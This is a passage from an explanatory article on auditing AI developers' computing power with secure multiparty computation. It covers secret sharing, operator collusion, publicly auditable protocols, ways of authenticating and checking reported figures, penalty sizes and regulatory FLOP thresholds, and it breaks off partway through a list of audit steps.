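In the chip count, rebuilding a developer's figure takes all three shares, so the figure stays secret even if two operators collude. *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols by De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), describes a scheme by Adi Shamir that can lower the number of shares required. To require two out of three, developer A hides its figure of 12 as the starting point of a straight line with a random slope, here 70. Working modulo the prime 101, it gives Server *z* the value 12 + 70*z*, so Servers 1, 2 and 3 receive 82, 51 and 20. Any two of them can calculate the slope from their two points, and then the starting point, 12. One server alone can't, because every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits its point.

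The audit can now survive the loss of a server, but two operators who collude can read everything. If any *k* of *n* shares rebuild a secret, then *k* − 1 operators can collude without learning it, and *n* − *k* can disappear without destroying it. These two numbers add up to *n* − 1, so for a given *n*, more protection against collusion means less protection against a server that fails or refuses to take part.

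Honest-majority protocols assume that fewer than half the servers are corrupt, which means at most one of three. Dishonest-majority protocols usually protect each party even if all the others are corrupt. An auditor and a developer computing together without anyone else need this stronger protection because neither has a third party to rely on.

Multiplication takes less computation and communication when a majority of the servers are honest. In a common three-server design, each server holds two of the three shares of every secret. Server 1 has the first and second, Server 2 the second and third, and Server 3 the third and first. The product of two secrets, *x* and *y*, has nine terms, and each server can compute three of them from the shares it holds. Server 1, for example, computes *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁. Each server adds up its three terms, hides the sum with a random mask and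 sends one number to a neighbour. This avoids having to prepare Beaver's random triples (*a*, *b* and *c*) beforehand, which is normally necessary with a dishonest majority and takes a lot of computation and communication when no server can rely on the others to be honest.

### Spying and cheating

Servers that follow the protocol can still learn the data if too many of them pool their shares, but the published total will be right. Malicious servers can also make the total wrong, and sometimes they can learn private data by breaking the protocol. In a garbled circuit, for example, the party that encrypts the lookup tables could prepare tables for a different calculation that outputs the other party's data.

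The usual defence against this is for the other party to demand many copies of the circuit, open a random selection to check them, and use the rest. De Viti and colleagues give a formula by which 40 copies are needed to keep the chance of undetected cheating below one in a trillion, although parties that repeat the same calculation many times need fewer.

With secret sharing, the servers attach a tag to each value instead. They jointly generate a random number α that no server has in full, and for every value *x* they hold shares of both *x* and α*x*. In the chip count, they would hold shares of 49 and 49α. If Server 1 publishes 97 instead of 96, the total becomes 50 but the tag is still 49α, not 50α, so the honest servers stop. To make the tag match, Server 1 would have to add α to its share of the tag, but it doesn't have α.

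Stopping protects the data, but nobody gets an answer. Only protocols for an honest majority can guarantee one. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications* (2025) shows how guaranteeing an answer can conflict with secrecy. Its protocol identifies cheating servers and opens their shares to the others so that the calculation can continue. If every server but one cheated, the last server would then hold every share of the input, so the protocol stops instead.

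### What each setting costs

In *CryptDough*, Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026) timed the same task under four sets of assumptions. A neural network classified 64 X-ray images, and the servers linked the results to 1,000 patient records and 16,000 blood oxygen measurements, then counted patients by diagnosis and treatment. The times below are for a simulated long-distance connection with a 20-millisecond round-trip delay.

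| Servers | How many may be corrupt | Behaviour of corrupt servers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | semi-honest | under 5 min |
| 3 | 1 | semi-honest | under 5 min |
| 4 | 1 | malicious | 18 min |
| 2 or more | all but one | malicious | just over 1 h |

On a fast local network, the semi-honest versions took about a minute. The times for a dishonest majority (the first and last rows) exclude the preparation of random triples, so the strongest protection takes longer than the table shows. Even so, an hour is short for an annual audit. The differences also matter less for simple totals, which involve no multiplication.

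De Viti and colleagues compared 25 protocols on tasks such as sorting and matrix multiplication, and found no overall winner. On a slow connection, for instance, a protocol that withstands malicious servers beat semi-honest garbled circuits, which transmit far more data. Calculations took longer with each added party, and the most widely used software works best with two or three. The researchers therefore advise using the smallest group of servers that provides the necessary trust.

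Distance between the servers also slows the calculation. Siim, in *Sharemind*, a presentation by one of the Cybernetica researchers, gives results for a later version of the Estonian VAT system. It processed 50 million transactions, the monthly load that the first prototype would have needed ten days for:

| Location of the three operators' servers | Time | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|
| One American region | 1 h 23 min | $61 |
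| Two European regions | 2 h 25 min | $91 |
| Both American coasts and Europe | 8 h 53 min | $150 |

These times would have met the tax board's complaint about speed, though not its analysts' objection to sharing their methods.

Protection against malicious servers depends on the software as well as the theory. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) found in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* that several published protocols leaked private values through the checks meant to catch cheating. One was the four-server protocol behind the 18-minute result above, including its version in MP-SPDZ, a popular software package. The package's maintainers have since released a fix, and Faisal and colleagues believe that their version was never vulnerable. Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) judged in *Rushing at SPDZ* that no open-source MPC software was ready for production use. An audit panel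 would need to pay for its own security review.

### Collusion leaves no trace

The protocol's checks can catch cheating in the computation, but they can't detect operators pooling their shares. Two operators who want to read the data can email each other their shares without changing the protocol's messages, the tags or the published answer. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that the data's owner cannot detect this, let alone prove it to a judge. The operators could also do it years after the audit if they kept their shares. They could run a second, private MPC to extract the one figure they want without showing each other their shares.

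They could also sell what they hold. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) studies operators who jointly hold a decryption key. If enough of them collude, they can sell a working key that doesn't reveal who sold it, and so profit without risk. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lack of accountability in ordinary secret sharing. Newer schemes can trace the sellers, but only if an investigator obtains the program the buyer uses to rebuild the secret.

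Some cryptographers have tried to deter collusion with money. Dziembowski and colleagues propose a scheme in which operators pay a deposit, and rebuilding the secret early requires a huge number of hash calculations. A single computer can do these quickly, but doing them inside an MPC is infeasible. At least one colluder therefore ends up with evidence against the others, which it can take to a judge who confiscates their deposits. The scheme is designed for secrets that will eventually become public, such as sealed bids, whereas a developer's figures may have to stay secret indefinitely. It also fails if one organisation controls enough of the servers, because that organisation has no partner who might betray it.

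In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues make no assumption about how the operators collude. Their simplest mechanism rewards the first operator to prove that it knows the secret and fines all the others, including any who took no part. To protect the innocent, they restrict which groups can rebuild the secret. In an example with seven servers, only seven groups of three can do so, and any two servers belong to exactly one of these groups, so the identities of two informers reveal the third colluder. But the deterrent in this example is guaranteed only if every operator wants to avoid losing money, and an intelligence service would willingly pay the fine.

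Since cryptography can't detect collusion and fines deter only some operators, secrecy depends mainly on who runs the servers and what they would lose by colluding.

### How Estonia and Boston chose their operators

Bogdanov and colleagues chose the first two operators for the Estonian VAT system because both had reasons to keep the invoices secret. The tax board was legally required to, and the traders' association represented the companies that the invoices came from. The third server went to an agency under the Ministry of Justice, which gave the state control of two of the three servers. Efficient three-server protocols generally tolerate only one corrupt operator, so the government could have read the invoices by instructing its own agencies to collude.

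The version Siim presents gives the third server to a watchdog NGO instead. This is a better choice because the tax office and the companies want opposite things from the data, and a watchdog can build its reputation by exposing either of them. Each operator can also veto a program, because the system runs only those that all three have installed. Bogdanov and colleagues relied on this to stop the tax board from isolating one company's figures with a long series of queries.

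In the study of Estonian students, the state also controlled two of the three servers. This mattered less there, because state bodies already held both sets of records, though they weren't supposed to combine them.

Boston's two operators, the university and the council, both want the pay report to succeed, so their interests aren't opposed. The employers are protected because neither operator has much use for a single company's payroll. If the operators colluded, both would also lose the legal protection that, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues, they have as long as they follow the protocol. The employers run no server, but they can refuse to take part in the next round. These safeguards seem sufficient for pay totals, but they would be weak protection for secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would pay for.

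### A panel for AI developers

An audit of AI developers would need something closer to the later Estonian design. Suppose a regulator, an industry body and a civil-society auditor each run one server. The regulator and the auditor might both want to know which developer had exceeded a limit, and might persuade themselves that the public interest justified looking. The regulator and the industry body could become too close, especially if officials hoped to work for developers later. The industry body and the auditor have opposing interests, unless the auditor depends on money from developers or their investors.

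Every pair of operators has a plausible motive to collude, so a protocol that two operators can break is too weak. The panel should use one that keeps the data secret as long as any single operator is honest. A developer then has to trust only one of the three, probably the industry body. A developer that distrusts the industry body because its competitors are also members could run a fourth server itself and rely on nobody else. The calculation would be slower, but speed matters little in an annual audit.

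The larger drawback is that any operator could then block an audit if it expected to dislike the answer. The law would have to require operators to finish the calculation. Some protocols offer "identifiable abort", which identifies at least one of the parties responsible when a calculation stops, so a regulator would know whom to penalise.

The operators also have to be independent in practice. Siim's tests ran entirely on Amazon's cloud for lack of money, but according to the presentation, a real system should use three different clouds. Otherwise one company physically controls all the shares. This is a particular problem for an AI audit because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers and also train AI models, so a panel that rented its machines could end up storing the shares with a company under audit. The operators would also need separate administrators, since one person with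 access to all three servers could copy all the shares.

If all three operators are in the same country, its government may be able to compel them to hand over their shares. Putting servers in rival states removes that risk. Suppose the United States and China each ran a server in a joint audit of their developers. Neither could read the data alone, and swapping shares would expose each country's own developers to the other. A French developer would not have this protection, because the two governments could swap shares of its data without exposing their own developers. France, or the developer, would need to run a server too.

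Adding a neutral operator and relying on an honest majority would make a joint audit less secure, because each state would have to worry that the other had recruited the neutral operator. The audit should therefore also use a protocol that stays secure even if all operators but one are corrupted.

Rivalry makes the two states unlikely to collude, but it gives each more reason to break into the other's server. If China stole the American server's shares, it would hold a complete set without anyone's cooperation, and the United States could do the same to China. Each country's developers would therefore depend on their own government to keep its server secure. Either state could also quit the computation before it produced an answer, so their agreement would have to treat quitting as seriously as turning away an inspector.

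### Results that outsiders can check

People who don't run one of the servers still have to decide whether to believe the result. Ordinary protection against malicious servers doesn't help them if all the operators are corrupt. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) presents a protocol for this case. Anyone who has the record of the computation can check that the output is correct, even if they took no part in it and every server cheated.

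Commitments that anyone can combine make such a check possible. Suppose each developer publishes C(*x*, *r*) = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ, where *x* is its figure, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are public values whose mathematical relationship nobody knows. Multiplying two of these commitments adds the numbers inside them. For the chip count,

C(12, *r*₁) × C(30, *r*₂) × C(7, *r*₃) = C(49, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃).

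The servers add up the hidden random numbers in the same way as the figures, and publish that sum with the total of 49. Anyone can then compute the right-hand side and compare it with the product of the developers' commitments. To claim a total of 50, the servers would need a different random number that gives the same result, and they have no feasible way to find one. Outsiders can also check multiplications, because the masked differences *d* and *e* in Beaver's method are already public, but they need commitments to *a*, *b* and *c* and proof that *c* = *ab*.

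Baum and colleagues built their protocol on SPDZ, a leading design that stays secure even if most of the servers are malicious, and estimate that the check roughly doubles the work of the main calculation. The person checking must go through the entire record. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the record with a short zero-knowledge proof, which the servers produce together. In a test auction with 125 bidders and 32 servers, the whole calculation took about four minutes, including 20 seconds to make the proof, and checking the proof took about 50 milliseconds. The method needs a one-time ceremony to generate public parameters, and anyone who learned all the secret random numbers used in it could forge proofs.

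Kanjalkar and colleagues describe which guarantees remain when more servers are corrupt than the threshold allows. A protocol is called "robust" if it also guarantees an answer.

| Protocol | Up to the threshold | Beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | secrecy, correctness | none |
| Publicly auditable | secrecy, correctness | correctness |
| Robust | secrecy, correctness, delivery | none |
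| Robust and publicly auditable | secrecy, correctness, delivery | correctness |

For an AI audit, this would make the panel easier to choose. The public could be sure the arithmetic was right without having a representative among the operators, so developers could have more say in who held their shares. But if all the operators colluded, they would read every developer's figures and still publish a total that passed the check. They could also refuse to publish anything.

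The check also starts from the developers' commitments, so it can't detect a figure that was already false when the developer committed to it.

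## False and missing inputs

If developer A reports 2 thousand chips instead of 12 thousand, the published total will be 39 thousand instead of 49 thousand, even if the protocol is secure against malicious servers. The protocol only replaces a trusted third party, who would have accepted the false figure too. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) allow for this in *Prio*, where they call a system robust if malicious participants can affect the result only by misreporting their own data.

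Inputs can fail in three ways. A developer can enter a wrong value, such as 2 instead of 12. It can change data after using it but before the audit, for example by submitting a different model from the one that made last year's decisions. Or it can leave something out, for example by truthfully counting the chips in its own buildings but not those it rents elsewhere. A remedy for one failure often doesn't fix the others. For example, a supplier's signature can show that a purchase was genuine, but not that there were no other purchases.

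### When lying costs the liar the answer

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out which questions give participants a reason to submit true inputs. In their model, several parties each send one input to a trusted centre, which computes an agreed function and tells everyone the result. Each party mainly wants to learn the true answer, and secondarily wants the others to get a wrong one. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the parties to biologists who have each decoded part of a genome. They all need the full sequence to publish, but each would like to be the sole author.

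Such parties have no reason to be honest when the computation is a sum. If developer A understates its figure by *d*, the announced total is too low by *d*, and developer A can add *d* back. In the chip count, developer A sees a total of 39, adds the 10 it left out, and knows that the true total is 49, while developers B and C believe it is 39.

With a median, however, a developer that lies may be unable to work out the true answer. The true figures are 12, 30 and 7, so the median is 12. If developer A, whose figure is 12, reports 2 instead, the centre announces 7. Developer A can then work out that one of the others has 7 and the other has at least 7, but not the exact third figure. If that figure is 9, the true median is 9, and if it is 12 or more, the true median is 12.

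For yes-or-no inputs and answers, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove exactly when honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by lying while the others tell the truth. The function must avoid two properties:

- It is *reversible* if some party can always flip the answer by flipping its own input. That party can lie and then read the result backwards. An example is whether the number of "yes" inputs is even.
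- It is *dominated* if one value of a party's input can settle the answer whatever the others enter. A party with that value already knows the answer, so it can lie without losing anything.

The second property affects the question of whether any developer has exceeded the limit. A developer that has exceeded it already knows the answer is yes. It can report that it hasn't, and the others may then get the answer "no". In the model, the centre can solve this by paying a small amount to anyone who reports being over the limit. Payments don't help with reversible functions if the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, payments can make any yes-or-no function safe, because the centre can base each party's reward on how well its report fits the others'.

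The theory is less reassuring for AI audits because it assumes that everyone wants the true answer, while a developer near a legal limit mostly wants a favourable one. The developer may not care what the median is, and a small payment would not persuade it to report a violation that carries a large fine. McGrew, Porter and Shoham later added two more motives, keeping one's own input private and learning other people's inputs, but not the wish for a particular result. The theory fits Boston's employers better, but the published totals there are sums, so an employer could lie and still work out the true total by correcting for its own lie.

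### Checking that a figure is possible

The easiest remedy is to reject impossible values. This matters more with secret sharing than on an ordinary form, because nobody sees the number and the arithmetic wraps around. In the chip count modulo 100, a developer that enters 95 has in effect entered minus 5, which subtracts 5 from the other developers' total.

Prio, a system for collecting statistics from many participants, can check that a hidden number is within a set range without revealing it. Suppose the limit is 63 thousand chips. Developer A writes 12 as six binary digits, 001100, and shares each digit separately among the servers. The servers then test whether each digit *b* satisfies *b* × *b* = *b*. If the modulus is prime, only 0 and 1 pass. (Modulo 100, 25 would pass too, since 25 × 25 = 625.) Six binary digits always represent a number from 0 to 63, and the servers can rebuild the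 figure from the shared digits using only additions and multiplications by public numbers.

Prio tests all the digits with only one multiplication of hidden numbers. Testing each digit separately would take six, each with its own messages. The developer, which knows all the digits, constructs two polynomials, *f* and *g*, that pass through the numbers to be multiplied. It then computes their product, *h*, and gives the servers shares of it. The servers choose a random point *r* and check that *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*) = *h*(*r*). If the developer had faked even one of the products, the two sides would be different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points, so the check would almost certainly fail.

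With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the same data with no privacy, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, the servers took less than two milliseconds per participant. The extra time would hardly matter in an audit of a few developers. Engineers from Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and the nonprofit ISRG are now writing a public specification for protocols of this kind, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026).

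Prio's checks are reliable only if every server is honest. A single corrupt server can't read the data but can make the result wrong, so an audit panel would need to run the same checks inside a protocol that withstands malicious servers.

The checks also can't detect a false value within the permitted range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars that report their speed. If the permitted range is 0 to 200 km/h, the system rejects a report of 100,000, but a car travelling at 150 can report 90. The plausible range for AI developers' values is very wide, so a simple limit would mostly catch typing errors.

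Checks that connect several figures are stronger. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, so a thousand of them running for 30 days can perform at most about 8 × 10²³ operations. A developer that declares a thousand of these chips and a larger 30-day training run in that format has made an error or lied, and the servers can detect this without seeing either number. But a developer that consistently understates both the number of chips and the size of the training run will pass the check.

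### Getting someone else to sign

To catch a plausible lie, the audit needs evidence from someone other than the developer. Cryptographers call this input authentication. For chips, it could work as follows:

1. When a supplier sells chips, it makes a commitment to the quantity, signs it and gives it to the buyer.
2. In the audit, the developer enters the quantities as secret shares, along with the signed commitments.
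3. The servers check that the signatures are valid and that each hidden quantity matches its commitment.
4. They add up the quantities and publish the total.

The servers can see how many purchases a developer made but not how large they were. The developer can't report a purchase of 12 as 2, because the supplier hasn't signed a commitment to 2. It could still hold back a purchase record, buy from a supplier outside the scheme, or find a supplier willing to sign a false quantity. A supplier that depends on a few large customers has a reason to sign false quantities for them, so its signature is weaker evidence.

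Other organisations can sign other kinds of data. A regulator that has tested a model can sign a commitment to its weights, so that the developer can't substitute another model later. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that the program that loads the weights has to compute their hash itself, from exactly the bytes it passes to the protocol. If the machine's operator supplied the hash instead, they could state the approved hash and load something else.

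The company that runs the training computers can also sign the record of a training run. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype training platform, an engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings. The platform runs the job, hashes the materials and results, and signs a record of them, so the engineer never writes the record. So far the prototype handles only fairly simple tasks on tables and images. It signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole the key could forge the history of any model on the platform. The signature would add little if a developer owned its data centres, because the developer would also be running the platform.

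### Fixing data when it is first used

Alteration is the easiest failure to prevent, because the developer only has to commit to the data early enough, and nobody has to know whether it is true. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that does this for models that several organisations train together under MPC. For instance, banks might train a shared credit model this way, and a customer who was refused a loan might later ask for an audit. Without an early commitment, even an auditor everybody trusted couldn't be sure that the banks had handed over the same data and model they originally used.

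Arc connects the stages with cryptographic receipts. During training, each data owner commits to its data, and the servers check that the commitment matches the data it entered. The servers then commit to the finished model, and everyone involved signs. When a customer gets a prediction, Arc also commits to the question and the answer. For an audit, the customer presents the receipt, and the owners enter their data and model again. The servers compare everything with the original commitments before they compute anything. If an input doesn't match, they learn which party entered it.

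The obvious way to compare hidden data with a commitment is to recompute a hash inside the MPC, but hashing involves a great many multiplications of hidden values. Arc treats the data as a polynomial instead. Suppose the data is the list 3, 5, 2, which gives

*g*(*B*) = 3*B* + 5*B*² + 2*B*³.

The owner commits to this polynomial. At the audit, the servers choose a random point, say 4, and compute the polynomial's value there from their shares. The value is 12 + 80 + 128 = 220, which is 18 modulo 101. The owner then has to prove that the committed polynomial also equals 18 at that point. If the owner had given the servers a 6 instead of the 5, they would get 34 and the proof would fail. The servers' part is fast because they only multiply hidden data by public numbers. Since the value 18 reveals a little about the data, Arc adds a random number to it before anyone sees it.

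Lycklama and colleagues compared this with two older methods, hashing and separate Pedersen commitments to each number. The times below are for semi-honest servers on a fast local network, and some of the longest are extrapolations.

| Task and model size | Training under MPC | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income, 3,000 parameters | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
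| Reading digits, 431,000 parameters | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
| Classifying photos (CIFAR-10), 3.9 million parameters | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| Answering questions about text, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc's receipts take up 496 bytes for a training run and 720 bytes for a prediction, regardless of model size. With Pedersen commitments, the photo classifier needs 5 gigabytes per prediction.

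The overhead of the commitments is therefore manageable, but training under MPC is a bigger problem. As the first column shows, training even a small model this way takes days, and AI developers train theirs without MPC. Arc allows for that, but then no honest server can guarantee that the training was done correctly, so the developer must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed data produced the committed model.

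Arc also accepts false data if it was false from the start. An early commitment still makes lying harder, because the developer has to choose its lie before it knows what an auditor will ask. If the developer commits to its computing logs every week, a false log has to stay consistent with every other record that is later revealed.

### Taking the record out of the developer's hands

Hardware could keep the log instead of the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design called FlexHEG, which puts an extra processor beside the AI chips in a tamper-proof case. The processor would count the chips' operations, hash the training data, and produce records that an outsider could verify. In a related proposal, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that an inspector can rerun short stretches and check that they lead from one copy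 to the next. According to the paper, that proposal still needs research and development. Logs made on the chip also depend on secure sensors and software, which do not exist yet according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

Equipment outside the chips avoids that dependence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the developer can check that it includes no actual data. Later the auditor picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must send the original data for those hashes to a secure facility, which reruns the declared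 work and compares the results.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Random checks therefore work well against widespread misreporting. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%, so an auditor worried about a single important record can't rely on random sampling.

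Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't prevent the work itself. Inspectors would also have to make sure there are no other cables.

A chip's electricity use is another record that the developer doesn't write. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe outside an Nvidia H200 chip to measure the current it drew. Software learned the current patterns of the declared work (running a finished model, or sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything different. Although it was given no examples of training, it detected all 188 episodes in which the operator had mixed training with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

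It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for a single chip, but 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at the same rate. The test used a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its behaviour to the detector.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves something out, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so the auditor knows something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any outward sign. An auditor can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording as carefully as the audit.

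A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied and their format. On an A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation in the 16-bit format alone. A reading of 2.19 joules could therefore mean anything from one trillion to almost two trillion operations.

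In the worst case, a meter could fail to exclude hidden computing equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips process some other formats faster.) This is a calculated limit and may not be achievable, but one constructed schedule did hide at least 41%. Giving the auditor further powers, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. All these figures assume that the declared work really ran, which a meter can't confirm.

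Business records are less precise but harder for a developer to control, because other companies keep them for their own purposes. Chip makers record sales, cloud companies record rentals and power companies send bills. An audit could match these records the way Estonia's VAT prototype matched invoices. A cloud company would enter the computing time it rented to each developer, each developer would enter the time it rented from the cloud company, and the servers would flag any difference without revealing the contracts. Matching is one of the few methods that can catch an omission, but it fails if both sides leave out the same deal. It also has little value when one company is on both sides, as when Google trains a model on its own cloud.

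### How large the penalty must be

None of these checks catches every lie, so an audit also depends on what happens to a developer that gets caught. Suppose a lie gains the developer *G* if it succeeds. The auditor detects it with probability *q*, in which case the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. On average, the lie is worth

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*.

It doesn't pay if this is negative, which means that *F* must be greater than *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

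| Chance of detection | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | the gain |
| 96% | 4% of the gain |

If hiding a training run is worth $100 million (*G*) and the auditor has a 5% chance (*q*) of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $1.9 billion to deter this. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, for example because it has already released the model and won customers, the penalty has to exceed *G*/*q*, or $2 billion.

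Fines of that size are hard to impose. The law may cap them, a small developer may be unable to pay, and a court may hesitate if the evidence comes from a calculation whose inputs nobody has seen. Large fines can also harm honest developers when checks make mistakes. If an honest developer has a 1% chance of being wrongly convicted and the penalty is 19 times the gain from lying, its expected loss is 19% of that gain. Raising the chance of detection is usually better. An increase from 5% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty by almost four-fifths.

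Commitments help with this because they let auditors recheck the same data later. If each yearly audit has an independent 5% chance of exposing an old lie, ten audits together have a 40% chance, and a penalty above 1.5 times the gain is enough to deter the lie. The developer must keep the data for all ten years, and the law must treat a missing file as seriously as a false one.

Deterrence depends on what the developer believes *q* to be. *Audits as Signals* (2014) notes that people who hide money in foreign banks have only a rough idea of how likely the tax authorities are to find it. A confidential audit may lose some of this useful uncertainty, because the server operators have to know which checks the protocol runs. It also loses the chance that an experienced official will look through the files and notice something odd. Detection therefore depends almost entirely on checks planned beforehand.

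### What nobody declared

Suppose a developer declares forty training runs. It can prove how many operations they used in total, that every log matches an earlier commitment, and that the right hardware signed each log. None of this is evidence about a forty-first run that it never logged. Similarly, a proof about declared training data can't show that nothing is missing, because it covers only the data that goes into it.

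An auditor can establish completeness only within a boundary set by someone other than the developer. FlexHEG's records could show that one chip did no undeclared work, provided that the extra processor counts every operation and the declared work accounts for all of them. The records would not cover chips without that processor. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed could cover all the traffic of one data centre, but they leave the problem of undeclared computers elsewhere to others.

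Finding those computers takes ordinary investigative work. Inspectors can trace chips from the factory, look for buildings that use unexplained amounts of electricity, follow payments to cloud companies, and protect employees who report violations. Secure computation can help them compare confidential lists, such as a chip maker's deliveries and the developers' inventories, but someone has to compile the lists first.

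The published answer should therefore state which data centres it covers. Signatures, meters and proofs can support a claim about how much computing power the forty registered data centres used. To support a claim about the developer's total use, someone must also have searched for unregistered data centres.

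## Totals of computing power across developers

Secure computation is good at adding up confidential figures, as Boston's pay totals show, so an industry total is an obvious first thing to ask AI developers for. The total could count chips, hours of chip use or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

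### Estimating training compute

One method starts from the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text therefore needs about

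*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. This holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are a "mixture of experts" and use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only the active ones.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed they reached.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov then revised an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which makes 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nesov also estimates that the training used about 25,000 of Nvidia's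 H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format, so at 40% of top speed those chips would need 84 days. As a quick check on a developer's figure, an auditor can compare an estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on chips and training time.

Nesov had earlier guessed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which implies 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about four times as many. Someone who follows chips and prices this closely can be wrong by that much, which is a reason to ask the developers.

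The two methods measure slightly different things, because only the chip method includes work that the developer had to repeat after a crash. Reinforcement learning complicates the count further, because the model learns from only some of the many answers it writes. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. An H100 also performs twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit number format as in the 16-bit one, so a developer that switches to the 8-bit format can report twice the operations from the same chips.

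### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. This threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months and noted that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. The Act's first substantive amendment came into force on 27 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), its most significant change was to postpone the rules for many high-risk AI systems.

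California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that this is too high because it misses some capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

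David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs. He spoke four days before Anthropic's disclosure, and his estimate is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's models.

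All these thresholds apply to single models, so an industry total can't show whether anyone has crossed one. A total of 10²⁷ could come from five models at 2 × 10²⁶ or from two hundred at 5 × 10²⁴.

A regulator may not need cryptography to get the total either. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An authority that can make every developer answer can add up the figures itself. Computing the total confidentially is more useful where nobody has that authority, as in a joint American and Chinese count, or where developers fear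 leaks from the regulator, as Estonian traders did.

### Running the count

The audit has five steps:

1. The developers and the auditor agree on what counts, in what unit and over what period.
2. Each developer works out its figure and publishes a commitment to it.
3. Each developer splits its figure into shares and sends one to each server.
4. The servers check the shares against the commitments and add them up.
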